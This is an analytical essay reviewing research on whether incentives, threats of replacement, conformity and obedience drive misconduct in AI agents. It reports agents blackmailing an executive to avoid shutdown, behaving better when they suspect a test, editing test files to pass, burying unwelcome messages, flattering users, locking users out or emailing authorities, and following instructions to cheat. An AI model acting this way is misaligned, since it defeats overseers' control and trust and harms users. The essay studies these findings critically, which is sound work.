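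In other settings, the prompt only stated the incentive. In one, an agent sorting a product manager's inbox was told that messages on a certain topic, such as billing complaints, counted against its performance metric. Zaman and colleagues compared settings by calculating a slope, which measures how strongly manipulation changes as the incentive grows. The average slope was 0.250 in bargaining and 0.181 in a committee choosing between candidates, the two settings where the incentive was part of the payoff. It was between 0.010 and 0.079 in the four settings where the prompt only stated the incentive, and they conclude that verbal incentives are inert.

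The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the gap suggests. Zaman and colleagues caution that slope sizes are not directly comparable across settings. In the inbox setting, the stated incentive had about three quarters of the effect of the strongest factor, the wording on whether manipulation was allowed. In the committee, the built-in incentive had less than a third of the effect of the strongest factor. The inbox average also combines models that differed widely, with slopes of 0.203 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.187 for Grok 4, and no more than 0.042 for the other four. Most of the support for the conclusion therefore comes from bargaining.

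The bargaining result still helps explain how the penalty worked. The models never received any tokens, so the penalty was as fictional as a promised bonus. It worked because it changed the total that the agent had been told to maximise, and an agent can calculate that total without caring about the result. An operator who wants an honest sales agent would do better to subtract falsified accounts from its score than to tell it that cheats lose their jobs.

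### Threats of replacement

The best-known evidence on the other side is *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The researchers placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies. In one scenario, an agent with access to company email learns that an executive is having an affair and intends to shut the agent down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

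The researchers also varied the supposed causes to test whether threats led to blackmail. Blackmail almost disappeared when there was neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict between the agent's goal and the company's plans. Either alone was enough to produce it in some models. A threat written into a prompt can therefore cause serious misconduct, even though an offer of 50 cents does not improve arithmetic.

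The threat could have led to the blackmail without fear. An agent that is switched off cannot finish its task, so resisting shutdown can follow from the task itself, much as honesty followed from the penalty in bargaining. This cannot be the whole explanation, because some models resorted to blackmail even when their replacement would pursue the same goals.

The agent could be imitating stories, which would explain the rest. The scenario contains a secret, a deadline and a man with something to hide, and characters in fiction usually make use of such things. The researchers had also deliberately removed most of the agent's other options. An agent that is imitating a story is still dangerous if its email account is real, but its behaviour would depend on how closely its workplace resembles a thriller, and most workplaces don't resemble one.

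In a version of the blackmail experiment that asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real, the model attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. The researchers did not assign these conclusions, so the comparison does not prove that recognising a test caused the restraint. If it did, tests understate how often an agent would behave this way in deployment. Test-like cues also affect routine tasks. In experiments by Ahmed and colleagues, wording that sounded like an exam lengthened the model's reasoning, often by hundreds of characters, with little consistent gain in accuracy.

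Later models did better, but the same doubt applies. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), the report published with the model, described much less misconduct of this sort, but the model's output also mentioned far more often that a scenario looked like a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that suspicion, misconduct rose in some of the tests. In the inbox setting of Zaman and colleagues, the newer Claude Opus 4.7 almost never buried a message, even when explicitly permitted to. That setting involved no threat of replacement, and the researchers did not measure whether models recognised it as a test.

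### Reward that has already acted

Reward in training, unlike a salary, works without anyone expecting it. In a basic form of reinforcement learning, a model produces an output *y* in a context *x*, a program scores it, and the parameters *θ* change as follows:

new *θ* = *θ* + *α* · *A* · ∇ log *π*(*y* | *x*)

Here *π*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives to that output, and the term beginning with ∇ is the direction to move the parameters to make it more likely. *A* is how much better the score was than a baseline, and *α* sets the step size. The updates make high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. These changes remain after training ends and the model is no longer scored.

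This is selection by past reward. A firm can end up with a dishonest sales force in a similar way, by keeping whoever sells most, even if none of the people it keeps ever thinks about the bonus. An agent that calculates future reward, by contrast, compares the consequences of its options and picks the best. When someone changes the payoffs, such an agent adjusts at once, as the reasoning models did in bargaining, while a disposition learned in training persists until somebody retrains the model.

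OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is an example of selection. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes how the model had been rewarded for responses that pleased users and became so flattering that it encouraged dangerous ideas. Its flattery did not depend on anticipating approval. An employee who flatters her manager to get promoted may stop when the manager leaves, but the model would flatter a user who could not reward it.

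Training can also favour calculating behaviour. Developers reward models for correctly solving mathematics and programming problems, and Arbel and colleagues argue that this makes models both able and inclined to pursue objectives. An agent with no personal stake in a sales target may then work out how to meet it because training favoured persistence, and would look to an observer like an ambitious employee.

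The developer set these rewards before an operator gave the agent its role. A company can therefore read every line of the prompt for its AI finance controller, find no bonus or threat, and still have an agent that training has pushed towards reporting success.

### Whether punishment can deter an agent

The law controls people who act for others partly through rewards and penalties. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) argues that these may not work on AI agents, which arguably lack the self-interest that rewards and penalties rely on. He quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey: "robots don't necessarily care about money". A developer might be able to build in some self-interest, but an agent that cared about its own resources would have a conflict of interest with its user, which is the problem penalties are meant to solve. Kolt adds that many failures of agents come from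 incompetence. For example, a fine won't teach a company's policy to a customer-service agent that misstated it because the question was unfamiliar.

Arbel and colleagues reply that deterrence requires only that an agent have goals. An agent planning an event or building an app needs money and computing power, and will change its plans when one route becomes more expensive. If a legal sanction hinders its goal more than the offence advances it, a competent agent will not commit the offence, whether or not it is conscious or cares about the law.

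Their main worry is that the wrong agent may be punished. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and suppose that Anna always gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. The problem is worse with AI agents, because many short-lived processes may share one goal, or a single system may contain several goals. They propose an "algorithmic corporation", which people would own and agents would run. It would hold the property that its agents need, so paying damages to a victim would reduce what the agents could achieve.

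Kolt doubts that agents have human self-interest, and Arbel and colleagues do not assume it, so they disagree less than it seems. The bargaining experiment supports Arbel and colleagues, but its conditions were very favourable to deterrence. The rules included the penalty and subtracted it from the total the agent was trying to increase. A court's fine is paid by the operator, months after the offence. By then the agent has finished the task, so the fine can no longer interfere with its goal, and the process that committed the offence may have stopped running. For a fine to deter an agent, the agent must know about it in advance and have a goal that the fine would still affect when it arrives.

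Deterrence through goals also gives an agent a reason to hide. Arbel and colleagues themselves expect agents whose actions may incur liability to obscure who was involved. Human fraudsters do the same, but many people also hold back out of shame, which does not depend on the odds of detection. An agent deterred only by the sanction has no reason to hold back when it calculates that no one will find out. Only training or limits on what it can do can then restrain it.

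### Reporting wrongdoing without fear

If fear keeps employees quiet, agents without it might speak up more, and some do so drastically. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) describes tests in which the model had command-line access, saw evidence of serious wrongdoing by its user, and had instructions to act boldly. The model sometimes locked the user out or emailed journalists and law enforcement.

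In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) staged misconduct in a range of workplaces and recorded whether agents disclosed it to outsiders without being asked. The disclosure rate varied widely between model families. It rose when the prompt urged the agent to act morally, and fell when the assigned task was more complex or when the agent had more tools and a detailed workflow.

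Agents do not report at high rates under every workload, although one would expect them to if fear were the main cause of silence and they lacked it. An agent can pass over fraud because its instructions direct it to something else. In Zaman and colleagues' inbox setting, Llama 3.3 70B diverted about a fifth more of the unwelcome messages than of the others, even when it was instructed never to let the topic affect how it handled them. Llama held back complaints much as Wells Fargo's managers held back bad news, but it had no consequences to fear.

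A direct test would give agents the same evidence of fraud with and without a warning that the company shuts down agents that complain. If the warned agents reported fraud less often, that would suggest a stated threat can silence an agent much as it silences a person, though the reason might again be that an agent cannot finish its work once it is shut down.

More reporting by agents would not necessarily be better. A human whistleblower risks her job and friendships, which suppresses many true reports but also gives her a reason to check her facts. An agent that misreads an invoice can accuse a supplier of fraud within seconds and loses nothing if it is wrong. A false accusation may seriously harm the supplier, so someone with access to the full records should review it before it leaves the company.

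## Conformity, face-saving and group identity

In 1955 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished normative conformity, in which people go along with a group to be accepted, from informational conformity, in which they do so to get the right answer. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) summarises the human research as finding that normative pressure is stronger when others can see what a person does, while informational conformity may change what the person privately believes. Someone who named the wrong line in Asch's experiment to avoid embarrassment would probably name the right one on a secret ballot, but someone who had come to doubt her eyes would still name the wrong one.

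Face-saving is a common form of normative conformity. A person's face is her standing with others, and she can lose it by being the only one to object or by admitting a mistake. Face matters more when colleagues are watching, when someone will judge her work afterwards, and when she has to meet the same people again. The employees Milliken and colleagues interviewed kept quiet mostly for reasons like these.

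People think of themselves partly as members of groups, and they tend to trust their own group. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) cites a 1990 version of Asch's test in which people followed an obviously wrong majority 32% of the time when nobody mentioned groups, 58% when the majority belonged to their own group, and 8% when it belonged to another.

Informational conformity is plausible in an agent that has little information beyond its colleagues' messages. Normative conformity is less plausible, since a typical agent has no standing that lasts beyond the task. However, the agent may have learned from human writing that people give way when others are watching, or that they believe insiders over outsiders.

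### Removing the speaker

Most conformity prompts name some speakers and repeat an answer, so a model that changes its own answer may be responding to the speakers or to the repeated answer. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) removed the speakers and kept the repeated answer.

Each trial put the same multiple-choice question to a model twice. The first prompt contained only the question and its options, and the researchers recorded the probability the model gave to each option letter. They then chose the most probable wrong option as the target. The second prompt added the model's first answer and six lines asserting that the target was correct. The researchers always took the most probable answer, so random sampling could not cause a change. They ran the trials on six models and seven sets of questions, and counted how often a model switched away from a correct answer.

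| Text inserted before the second reading | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders, such as to review the question | 19.7% |
| "The answer is B", with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same lines, labelled "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on | 57.4% |
| Named peers in a conversational tone | 66.8% |
| A panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

The request to double-check measures how often a model drops a correct answer just because it has to answer twice, which is 10.3% of the time. An unattributed assertion raises this rate by 56.2 percentage points to 66.5%, and attributing the assertion to an expert panel raises it by another 12.9 points to 79.4%. The bare assertion thus accounts for about four fifths of the total increase of 69.1 points. Labelling the lines as coming from people lowers the rate by 9.1 points. The six neutral reminders are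 arguably a fairer baseline, since they also add text, and the assertion still adds 46.8 points to that baseline.

Hu and Qu suggest that models treat the repeated answer as evidence, which would make most of this conformity informational. If the models conformed to gain acceptance, removing the people should have removed most of the effect. Several of Hu and Qu's controls also support the informational explanation. Rewording each line hardly changed the rate (65.9%), while asserting an option that did not exist lowered it to 15.2%. Putting the answer in a "retrieved reference" had as much effect as the expert panel (80.4%).

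Evidence can't be the whole explanation, though. In a smaller test on two of the models, the researchers introduced the same six lines with different phrases. The models abandoned 98.7% of their correct answers when the lines were attributed to an expert, 91.5% when they were attributed to a person, and 52.0% when they were described as an unrelated random string. A random string is not evidence, so part of the effect may be a tendency to repeat whatever answer is in the context. The models may also have been deferring to the user, since the lines arrive with the question and a model trained to defer to its user could read them as the user's opinion. Hu and Qu doubt this because the rate of abandoned answers was already near its maximum when no source was named, but that would also be true if the models took the user to be the source.

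When the models changed a correct answer, they gave the new, wrong one an average probability of 0.92. That number describes only the answer a model is about to give, so it doesn't show whether the model was persuaded, whereas a person that confident would seem to have been persuaded and not just to be keeping the peace. In Bose's transcripts, gpt-oss-120B wrote down the right answer and then overrode it, which looks more like public compliance than persuasion.

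All six were small open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and they answered without reasoning first. Companies would normally use a much larger model as an agent. Using a larger model may not solve the problem by itself, since the largest of three Qwen models was more easily swayed than the smallest.

### Named and secret ballots

Bito and colleagues looked for normative conformity using a question with no right answer. They told the model that it was in a meeting of 20 people who would vote on whether to display an apple or a banana in a room. They assigned it a private preference, say for the apple, and told it that some of its colleagues preferred the banana. The model then voted, in one version by secret ballot and in the other with its name and vote visible to everyone.

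The sentence about the named ballot raised conformity in four of the six models. Two other conditions under which people save face also raised it. Telling the models that the vote would count in a performance review did so in five, including GPT-5.1, which had hardly reacted to the named ballot. Telling them that the colleagues were regular teammates, not strangers, did so in four, and one of the two exceptions, Llama 3.1 70B, already conformed every time.

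For comparison, the researchers changed how much the colleagues knew. The colleagues had either inspected the room and noted its wall colour and lighting, or never seen it. Five models also conformed more when the colleagues had inspected the room. A cue about reliability fully explains that result, but not the effect of the named ballot, because a vote's visibility has no bearing on which fruit suits the room. Bito and colleagues therefore have a real case against treating all conformity in models as informational.

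However, the models could have produced the named-ballot result without any wish to belong, by reproducing a pattern from their training data. Office scenes in that data probably include many people who side with their colleagues once their names are attached. In the performance review example, the prompt never specified which vote the reviewer would reward, but the models behaved as if it were agreement.

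The experiment also tested only one trivial decision, and five of the models ran with randomness at or near zero, so most of the 120 runs per condition probably repeated the same calculation. It is unclear whether an agent prompted to act as a finance controller would give up a well-founded objection as readily as an assigned fruit preference.

Bito and colleagues also measured how the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B changed between the secret and the named ballot, and between uninformed and informed colleagues. Up to about the 25th layer, the two changes pointed in different directions, which the researchers take as a sign that the two kinds of conformity have different internal mechanisms. But a sentence about ballots and a sentence about wall colours would produce different activity even if the mechanisms were the same. The researchers did not test whether altering this activity changed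 the votes.

Keeping votes secret reduces conformity in people by removing the audience. It also reduced conformity in four of these six models, so an operator can use it even without knowing why the models conform.

### Group labels

Soffer and colleagues tested 12 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on nine sets of questions. Each model first answered every question alone. For each question it got right, it was then asked again from scratch, this time after seven scripted participants had all given the same wrong answer. Without group labels, the models adopted that answer 13.3% of the time.

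The researchers then added one sentence assigning the model to a group and put a group label on each participant's line. The groups were Blue and Green, AI and human, or two families of models. On average across these groupings, conformity rose to 16.7% when the majority shared the model's group and fell to 7.6% when it did not. Both changes are in the same direction as in humans, but the gap between same-group and other-group majorities is 9 points, compared with 50 in the human results. The largest drop, to 4.2%, came from the meaningless labels Blue and Green. The exception was human majorities, which the models followed about as often as unlabelled ones.

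Soffer and colleagues call this "bias without a motive". They think models have learned the habit from the many texts in which people trust insiders and doubt outsiders, and reproduce it though they have no group to belong to. Another possibility is that mentioning two groups in a prompt implies that the difference matters. Either would explain why asking the models to reason before answering removed most of the effect. With reasoning, the rates were 8.1% for the model's own group and 5.6% for the other, neither reliably different from the 6.7% without labels.

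An explicit cue about reliability had a larger effect than group membership. When the prompt described the participants as "safety-aligned" and did not mention the model's own status, conformity rose to 19.6%, and when it described them as unaligned, conformity fell to 6.2%. Even when the model was also described as unaligned, an unaligned majority did not raise conformity above the unlabelled level. The models could not check any of these labels, so anyone who could write one into a message could gain influence over them.

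Bito and colleagues found that influence can spread through even weaker cues. Four of their six models were more likely to follow a speaker whom others had backed in earlier discussions, which is a sensible use of reputation. Three of those four were also more likely to follow a stranger wearing the same colour of shirt as that speaker, while the fourth was less likely to. The other two models never conformed.

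Giving peers a track record helps separate the wish to belong from the use of evidence. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) had six scripted peers answer several questions before the test question. Without this history, five models of the GPT-4o generation dropped an average of 23.5% of their correct answers when the peers gave a wrong one. The figure was 31.3% when the peers had been right on the earlier questions and then gave a wrong answer. When the peers had been wrong earlier but were now right, the models dropped 47.2% of the answers they had got right alone. An agent that wanted to belong would have had good reason to keep its answer, because the whole group agreed with it. Distrust of unreliable peers fits this result better, though the models may also have been continuing the pattern of wrong answers in the transcript.

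Models also yield more readily to peers who call content unsafe than to peers who call it safe. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, had six open models judge whether content was safe, then showed them peer judgements that contradicted their own. The models switched from "safe" to "unsafe" 75.3% of the time, but from "unsafe" to "safe" only 16.8% of the time. The two figures come from different mixtures of models and items, so the exact gap is uncertain. Caution learned in post-training could produce such a gap, whereas a general tendency to agree would not.

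### When the answer is obvious

In Bose's experiments, models almost never followed a wrong majority on Asch's line-comparison task unless the prompt named the experiment. But the small models in Hu and Qu's study abandoned most of their correct answers. Part of the difference comes from how unsure the model is of the answer.

In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) measured conformity in six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used sentences with a missing word, such as one about a surgeon who remained "______" despite the chaos around her. They first had each model fill each blank 100 times to see how often it used each word. Then they had it choose between its most frequent word and a less frequent one, 100 times alone and 100 times after a group of invented participants had all picked the less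 frequent word.

With ten participants, the share of answers using the group's word rose by 49 percentage points when it was another word the model often used. The share rose by 30 points when the model had never used the word but it gave the sentence much the same meaning, and by 24 points when the meaning was partly similar. When the word clearly changed the meaning, the average change was zero, and none of the 60 questions of this type showed a significant increase.

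Rajasekaran and Vasileiou call a model's shifts towards words it had not produced "normative", without claiming that the model feels social pressure. The label is still misleading, because a near-synonym is a reasonable answer whether or not the model had produced it. Asch's participants were remarkable because they endorsed plainly wrong answers. The recent models showed no sign of normative conformity by that standard.

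Difficulty also mattered in Soffer and colleagues' experiments, where each model tended to conform most on the tasks that were hardest for the other models. Even Asch's line-matching task was hard for the smaller models. The researchers drew the lines as rows of equals signs, and models with up to 4 billion parameters matched them correctly only 48% of the time when alone, compared with 96% for models with 27 billion or more. Five of the 12 models exceeded the human conformity rate on this task, and all five had 8 billion parameters or fewer.

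Uncertainty does not fully explain why models conform. In Hu and Qu's study, models abandoned their first answer in more than half of the cases where they had given it a probability above 0.99. Soffer and colleagues tested three of the same models, and none followed an unlabelled majority more than 16.9% of the time. The two studies used partly overlapping question sets and nearly identical labels ("Person 1" and "Participant 1"). One important difference is that Hu and Qu showed the model its own answer, contradicted it and asked again, which may have implied that the answer was wrong, while Soffer and colleagues presented each question afresh. No experiment has yet isolated this difference, but it could matter a great deal in practice, because agents that review each other's work are often asked to reconsider.

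### A single dissenter

One ally is usually enough to help a person resist the majority. When a single confederate gave the right answer in Asch's experiments, conformity fell from about 32% to 5.5%. An ally shows that it is acceptable to disagree, which reduces normative pressure. The ally's answer is also a little evidence, but if participants had only been counting opinions, one ally against a majority of six or more should have made much less difference.

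Models behave more as if they were counting answers. In the study by Soffer and colleagues, replacing one of the seven wrong participants with a correct one barely changed average conformity, which went from 13.3% to 14.1%. Conformity fell by at most 3.5 points in all four models with at least 27 billion parameters, and rose in five smaller models. As more allies were added, conformity in the larger models fell steadily towards zero. In the smaller ones it changed little until there were three or four allies, when the two sides were nearly equal or the correct side had a majority.

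Group labels changed the effect of the ally, as the average rates for answers without reasoning show.

| Wrong majority | No ally | Ally from the model's group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the model's group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| From the other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

When a correct outsider contradicted a model's own group, the model became more likely to follow the group's mistake, perhaps because the contrast drew attention to the group labels. This effect disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, but an ally from a model's own group still helped it resist a wrong majority of outsiders.

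Other studies disagree about whether a lone ally reduces conformity. Soffer and colleagues cite an experiment with images in which a small share of correct answers reduced it, and one with multiple-choice questions in which a single correct ally increased it in most models. Dividing the majority further has a clearer effect. In *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024), unanimous wrong answers from other participants greatly reduced a small Llama model's accuracy, but varied answers did not. Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, found that a unanimously wrong panel caused about 2.2 times as many harmful changes of answer as a mixed one.

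A correct minority may still fail to win over the rest. When Hu let groups of agents revise their answers in response to one another, the majority outvoted a correct minority in 71–100% of qualifying cases, though only about 5 to 21 cases qualified. Groups that began mostly wrong usually stayed wrong. On questions built around common misconceptions, they reached a correct consensus in at most 32% of cases, compared with at least 71% for groups that began mostly right. A company that adds one dissenting agent to a committee, hoping for the effect Asch saw in people, may gain little.

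### How conformity can trap a population

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) explains how a group can stay in a state that its members would not choose on their own. In the simulations, every agent runs on the same model and holds one of two opinions. At each step, the program picks a random agent, shows it all the others' opinions and prompts it to state which opinion it supports. The agents exchange no arguments and remember nothing.

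The state of the group is *m*, the number of agents holding the first opinion minus the number holding the second, divided by the total. It is 0 when the group is evenly split and 1 or −1 when it is unanimous. The researchers measured how often an agent chose the first opinion at different values of *m*, and found that one formula fitted almost all cases:

P(*m*) = ½ {tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)] + 1}

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The number *β* measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and *h* measures their own bias, which is positive if they favour the first opinion. The formula would be the same whether an agent trusted the others, feared their disapproval or copied the most frequent answer, so it cannot be used to tell why an agent follows the majority.

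A group settles where the agents' choices reproduce the existing balance, so that *m* = tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)]. If *β* is 1 or less, there is only one such state, and it agrees with the agents' bias. If *β* is greater than 1, a second stable state on the opposite side exists as long as the bias is weaker than a critical value:

*h*_c = √(1 − 1/*β*) − (1/*β*) artanh √(1 − 1/*β*)

Here artanh is the inverse of tanh. For *β* = 2 the critical value is about 0.27. Suppose the bias is 0.2. An agent facing an evenly split group then chooses its preferred opinion 69% of the time, so a group that starts out balanced will normally settle on that opinion. But if more than about 71% of the agents start with the other opinion, conformity outweighs the bias, and the group moves to a state in which about 94% hold that other opinion. A large group can stay in this state for a very long time.

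De Marzo and colleagues measured *β* and *h* for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. More than 60% of the pairs met the condition for a trapped state with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with a Gemini model and about 30% with a ChatGPT model. Groups of 50 Gemma agents, split evenly at the start between gender self-identification and biological sex classification, always settled on self-identification. When 90% started on biological sex classification, virtually all ended there. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, Gemma agents returned to renewable energy from every starting point. The researchers then ran new simulations with 20 pairs per model, starting with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side. The predicted boundary correctly separated the groups that stayed there from those that returned to the favoured side.

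"Misaligned" here means only that a group holds the opposite of the opinion it would choose from an even start, whether or not the opinion it holds is harmful. The agents also choose only between two bare labels, while agents at work can usually exchange reasons and check records. Hu's groups did get stuck on factually wrong answers, but their members also saw only a summary of one another's answers.

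A trapped state can also outlast its cause. De Marzo and colleagues added agents that never changed their opinion to a group of 50 and later removed them. On the gender question, 35 such agents moved the group to the other side, and it stayed there after they were removed. On the energy question, even 225 produced no lasting change. The researchers warn that small numbers of adversarial agents could tip a population, but 35 is a large number to add to a group of 50. The number needed depends on *β* and *h*, so an operator would have to measure both for the particular model and decision to know how many compromised agents the group could withstand.

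## Obedience and trained instruction-following

Milgram argued that people under orders hand responsibility for their actions to the authority. Other psychologists think his participants obeyed because they identified with the purpose of the research, or because each small step made it harder to justify refusing the next one. A language model may obey without any of these processes, because its developers trained it to follow instructions.

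### How training produces deference

A model that has only been pre-trained does not reliably follow instructions. Given the sentence "Summarise this contract", it may continue with a second request, because such sentences often appear in lists of tasks. Developers change this with instruction tuning, in which they collect instructions paired with good responses and train the model to predict the response. In nearly all of these pairs the assistant does the task, so doing the task becomes the likely continuation of an instruction.

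In preference training, people or other models then compare two answers to the same instruction and pick the better one. Developers often use these choices to fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score *r* such that

P(raters prefer *a* to *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp[*r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*)])

Equal scores mean that raters are equally likely to prefer either answer, and a lead of 2 means that they should prefer the higher-scoring one about 88% of the time. The developer then trains the language model towards high-scoring answers. Raters mostly prefer answers that follow the instruction, and they often like answers that agree with them. Neither kind of training requires the model to think that anyone is entitled to give it orders.

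Many developers also train models to rank the sources of their instructions. The developer's own rules usually come first, followed by the system prompt, where the operator puts the agent's role, and then the user's messages. Documents and tool results count only as information. A message's rank therefore depends on where it sits in the context. An order from a chief-executive agent may reach the finance controller as a user message or as a tool result, depending on how the operator built the system, and in principle only the user message has authority. Models apply the ranking unreliably. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) cites work by Wallace and colleagues from 2024 in which models often gave instructions the wrong priority.

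Refusal training works against compliance. Developers add examples in which the right response is to decline, and raters reward refusals of harmful requests. Okamoto and colleagues point out that helpfulness and safety compete during training, and that standard preference training has no mechanism to prevent helpfulness from overriding safety when they conflict. Almost any instruction triggers compliance, but the model must recognise that a particular request is harmful before it refuses.

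### The same dishonest orders for people and machines

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, gave human and machine agents the same written instructions, some of which asked them to cheat. In one task, the agent reports ten die rolls for a principal, the person who earns one cent per point reported. "Full cheating" meant reporting a six every time. The researchers had 390 participants write instructions for this agent, and about a quarter of the instructions asked for some dishonesty. In a second task, the agent declares the principal's earnings, on which a 35% tax goes to the Red Cross, and full cheating meant declaring nothing.

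When told to cheat fully, human agents complied roughly 25–40% of the time. Machine agents complied about 95% of the time in the die-roll task and about 60% in the tax task. The researchers also gave each kind of agent the instructions written for the other, without telling either. The difference remained, so it was not caused by principals writing differently to machines.

The human agents earned more if they followed their instructions, yet most refused or cheated less than the principal had asked. The models would have lost nothing by refusing, but they usually complied. Having nothing to lose therefore does not make an agent more likely to refuse. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people are reluctant to cheat because they do not want to see themselves as dishonest, and that machines have no such reluctance to weigh against an instruction. That may be true, but the models may also have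 treated the die rolls as a game in which a false report hurt nobody. They complied less often in the tax task, which fits this reading because tax evasion is a familiar kind of wrongdoing.

The researchers then tried three safeguards: a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness, a reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and an outright ban on misreporting. They tested each in two places, the system prompt and the end of the principal's instructions. In the die-roll task, all six versions got GPT-4 to refuse more often than not. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 kept cheating in most cases under every version except the ban at the end of the principal's instructions.

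A ban in the system prompt had less effect than one in a user's message, although it should have had more if models defer to rank. The models may have given more weight to the most recent text, or they may have treated the ban added in the user's message as a change of mind by the principal.

All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and nobody appears to have published a replication with current ones. The closest later evidence is *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), which gave five newer models coding tasks they could not complete honestly because one test contradicted the instructions. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts and reported the contradiction in 238 of them. The other three models cheated in 264 of 360 attempts, for example by editing the test file, and clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 27% of those cases. Pressure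 in the prompt raised the odds of cheating by a factor of 1.76, though the statistical evidence is marginal (*p* = 0.046).

Nobody ordered these models to cheat, so the experiment concerns temptation more than obedience. Still, models of the same generation ranged from never cheating to cheating most of the time, which is a good reason not to treat the 95% from the die-roll task as a fixed property of language models. The range also suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating.

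### Rank and legitimacy

In one of Milgram's later variations, far fewer people obeyed when the orders came from an apparently ordinary man instead of the experimenter. Two studies have examined whether agents' obedience also depends on who gives the orders.

In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) had six models act out conversations between people of unequal rank, such as a principal and a teacher or a chief financial officer and an accountant. One character made an unsafe request, from a set that models ought to refuse, and the other responded. The paper concludes that low-status agents comply more, which could refer to the character who asks or the one who answers. The results table resolves this ambiguity by separating the conversations by the rank of the character who asks.

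| Model | Compliance when the requester has lower status | Compliance when the requester has higher status |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.1% | 11.5% |
| Phi-3-Med | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5 | 5.2% | 7.4% |

All six models complied more with a superior, as people do. But the largest gap is 3.7 percentage points, and the models refused at least 88% of requests whoever made them. Another language model judged whether each reply complied, and human annotators agreed with such judgements in only about four fifths of the cases they checked. Some figures differ between the paper's tables. In a comparison of model sizes, Mistral 24B did not comply more with superiors. The effect is probably real in some models, but small. Since the models were writing lines for characters, it may reflect how teachers usually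 talk to principals in the training data.

Vijjini and colleagues tried to find out which stage of training produces the effect by comparing instruction-tuned versions of two models with versions that had also gone through preference training. They found no significant difference and conclude that the effect comes mostly from pre-training and the conversation itself. The comparison can't establish that, because both versions had already learned to follow instructions. They would also have to test the models before instruction tuning.

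Okamoto and colleagues tested authority in a more ordinary setting, with twelve models each working as a purchasing assistant in a company's chat system. The system prompt mentioned an environmental regulation on large purchases, and suppliers with the right certificate cost almost twice as much as the others. When the prompt stated the rule as a command, with no penalty or other pressure, ten of the models always chose a certified supplier.

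The researchers then used a milder wording, which only told the assistant that the regulation existed, and added a manager's permission to use any supplier. In 15 of the 48 combinations of model and penalty level, the assistant never chose a certified supplier. A board policy of keeping costs down had an even more consistent effect. The assistant was often more resistant to employees who claimed in the chat to have the authority to make an exception. This is roughly what the ranking of sources should produce, since the manager's permission and the board's policy were in the system prompt and the employees' claims were not.

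Employees steered the models away from certified suppliers most effectively by mentioning a deadline. With the mild wording, a small fine and no further instruction to obey the law, every model then chose a certified supplier in 9% of cases or fewer. A deadline carries no authority, so if the models were deferring to office, a claim of rank should have worked better. A trained disposition to help the person asking explains the result more easily. The models may also have been partly following the prompt, which told the assistant to care about cost and delivery times, and the certified suppliers took about a week to deliver.

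### Strain, small steps and distance

An agent cannot show visible strain as Milgram's men did, but it does produce text. In 96% of the 6,743 violations that Okamoto and colleagues classified, the assistant mentioned the regulation, often while explaining why it had set it aside. A supervisor can treat these mentions as a warning, much as an onlooker in Milgram's laboratory could have treated the men's distress. They are not evidence of reluctance, though, because an assistant explaining a purchase would naturally mention the relevant regulation. It is still an open question whether anything inside a model corresponds to strain.

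In Milgram's experiments, the shocks rose 15 volts at a time, so a participant who had given one had little reason to refuse the next. For agents, the evidence on gradual commitment is mixed. Attackers sometimes get a model to answer a harmful question by first asking a series of innocent-looking ones. But in the conversations that Vijjini and colleagues studied, compliance fell slightly over time. When a superior made the request, GPT-5's compliance rate fell from 7.6% at the fifth turn to 7.1% at the fifteenth. This is weak evidence against gradual commitment, because the requests did not escalate as Milgram's did.

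Purchasing assistants that had chosen an uncertified supplier also often switched to a certified one when the employee merely asked them to double-check. A person committed to the choice would be more inclined to defend it. Bose's trials, which found no sunk-cost effect, also suggest that past commitments influence models less than people. When gradual escalation does work on a model, it may be because its earlier answers are still in the context and make the next one look like more of the same, rather than because the model needs to justify a past decision.

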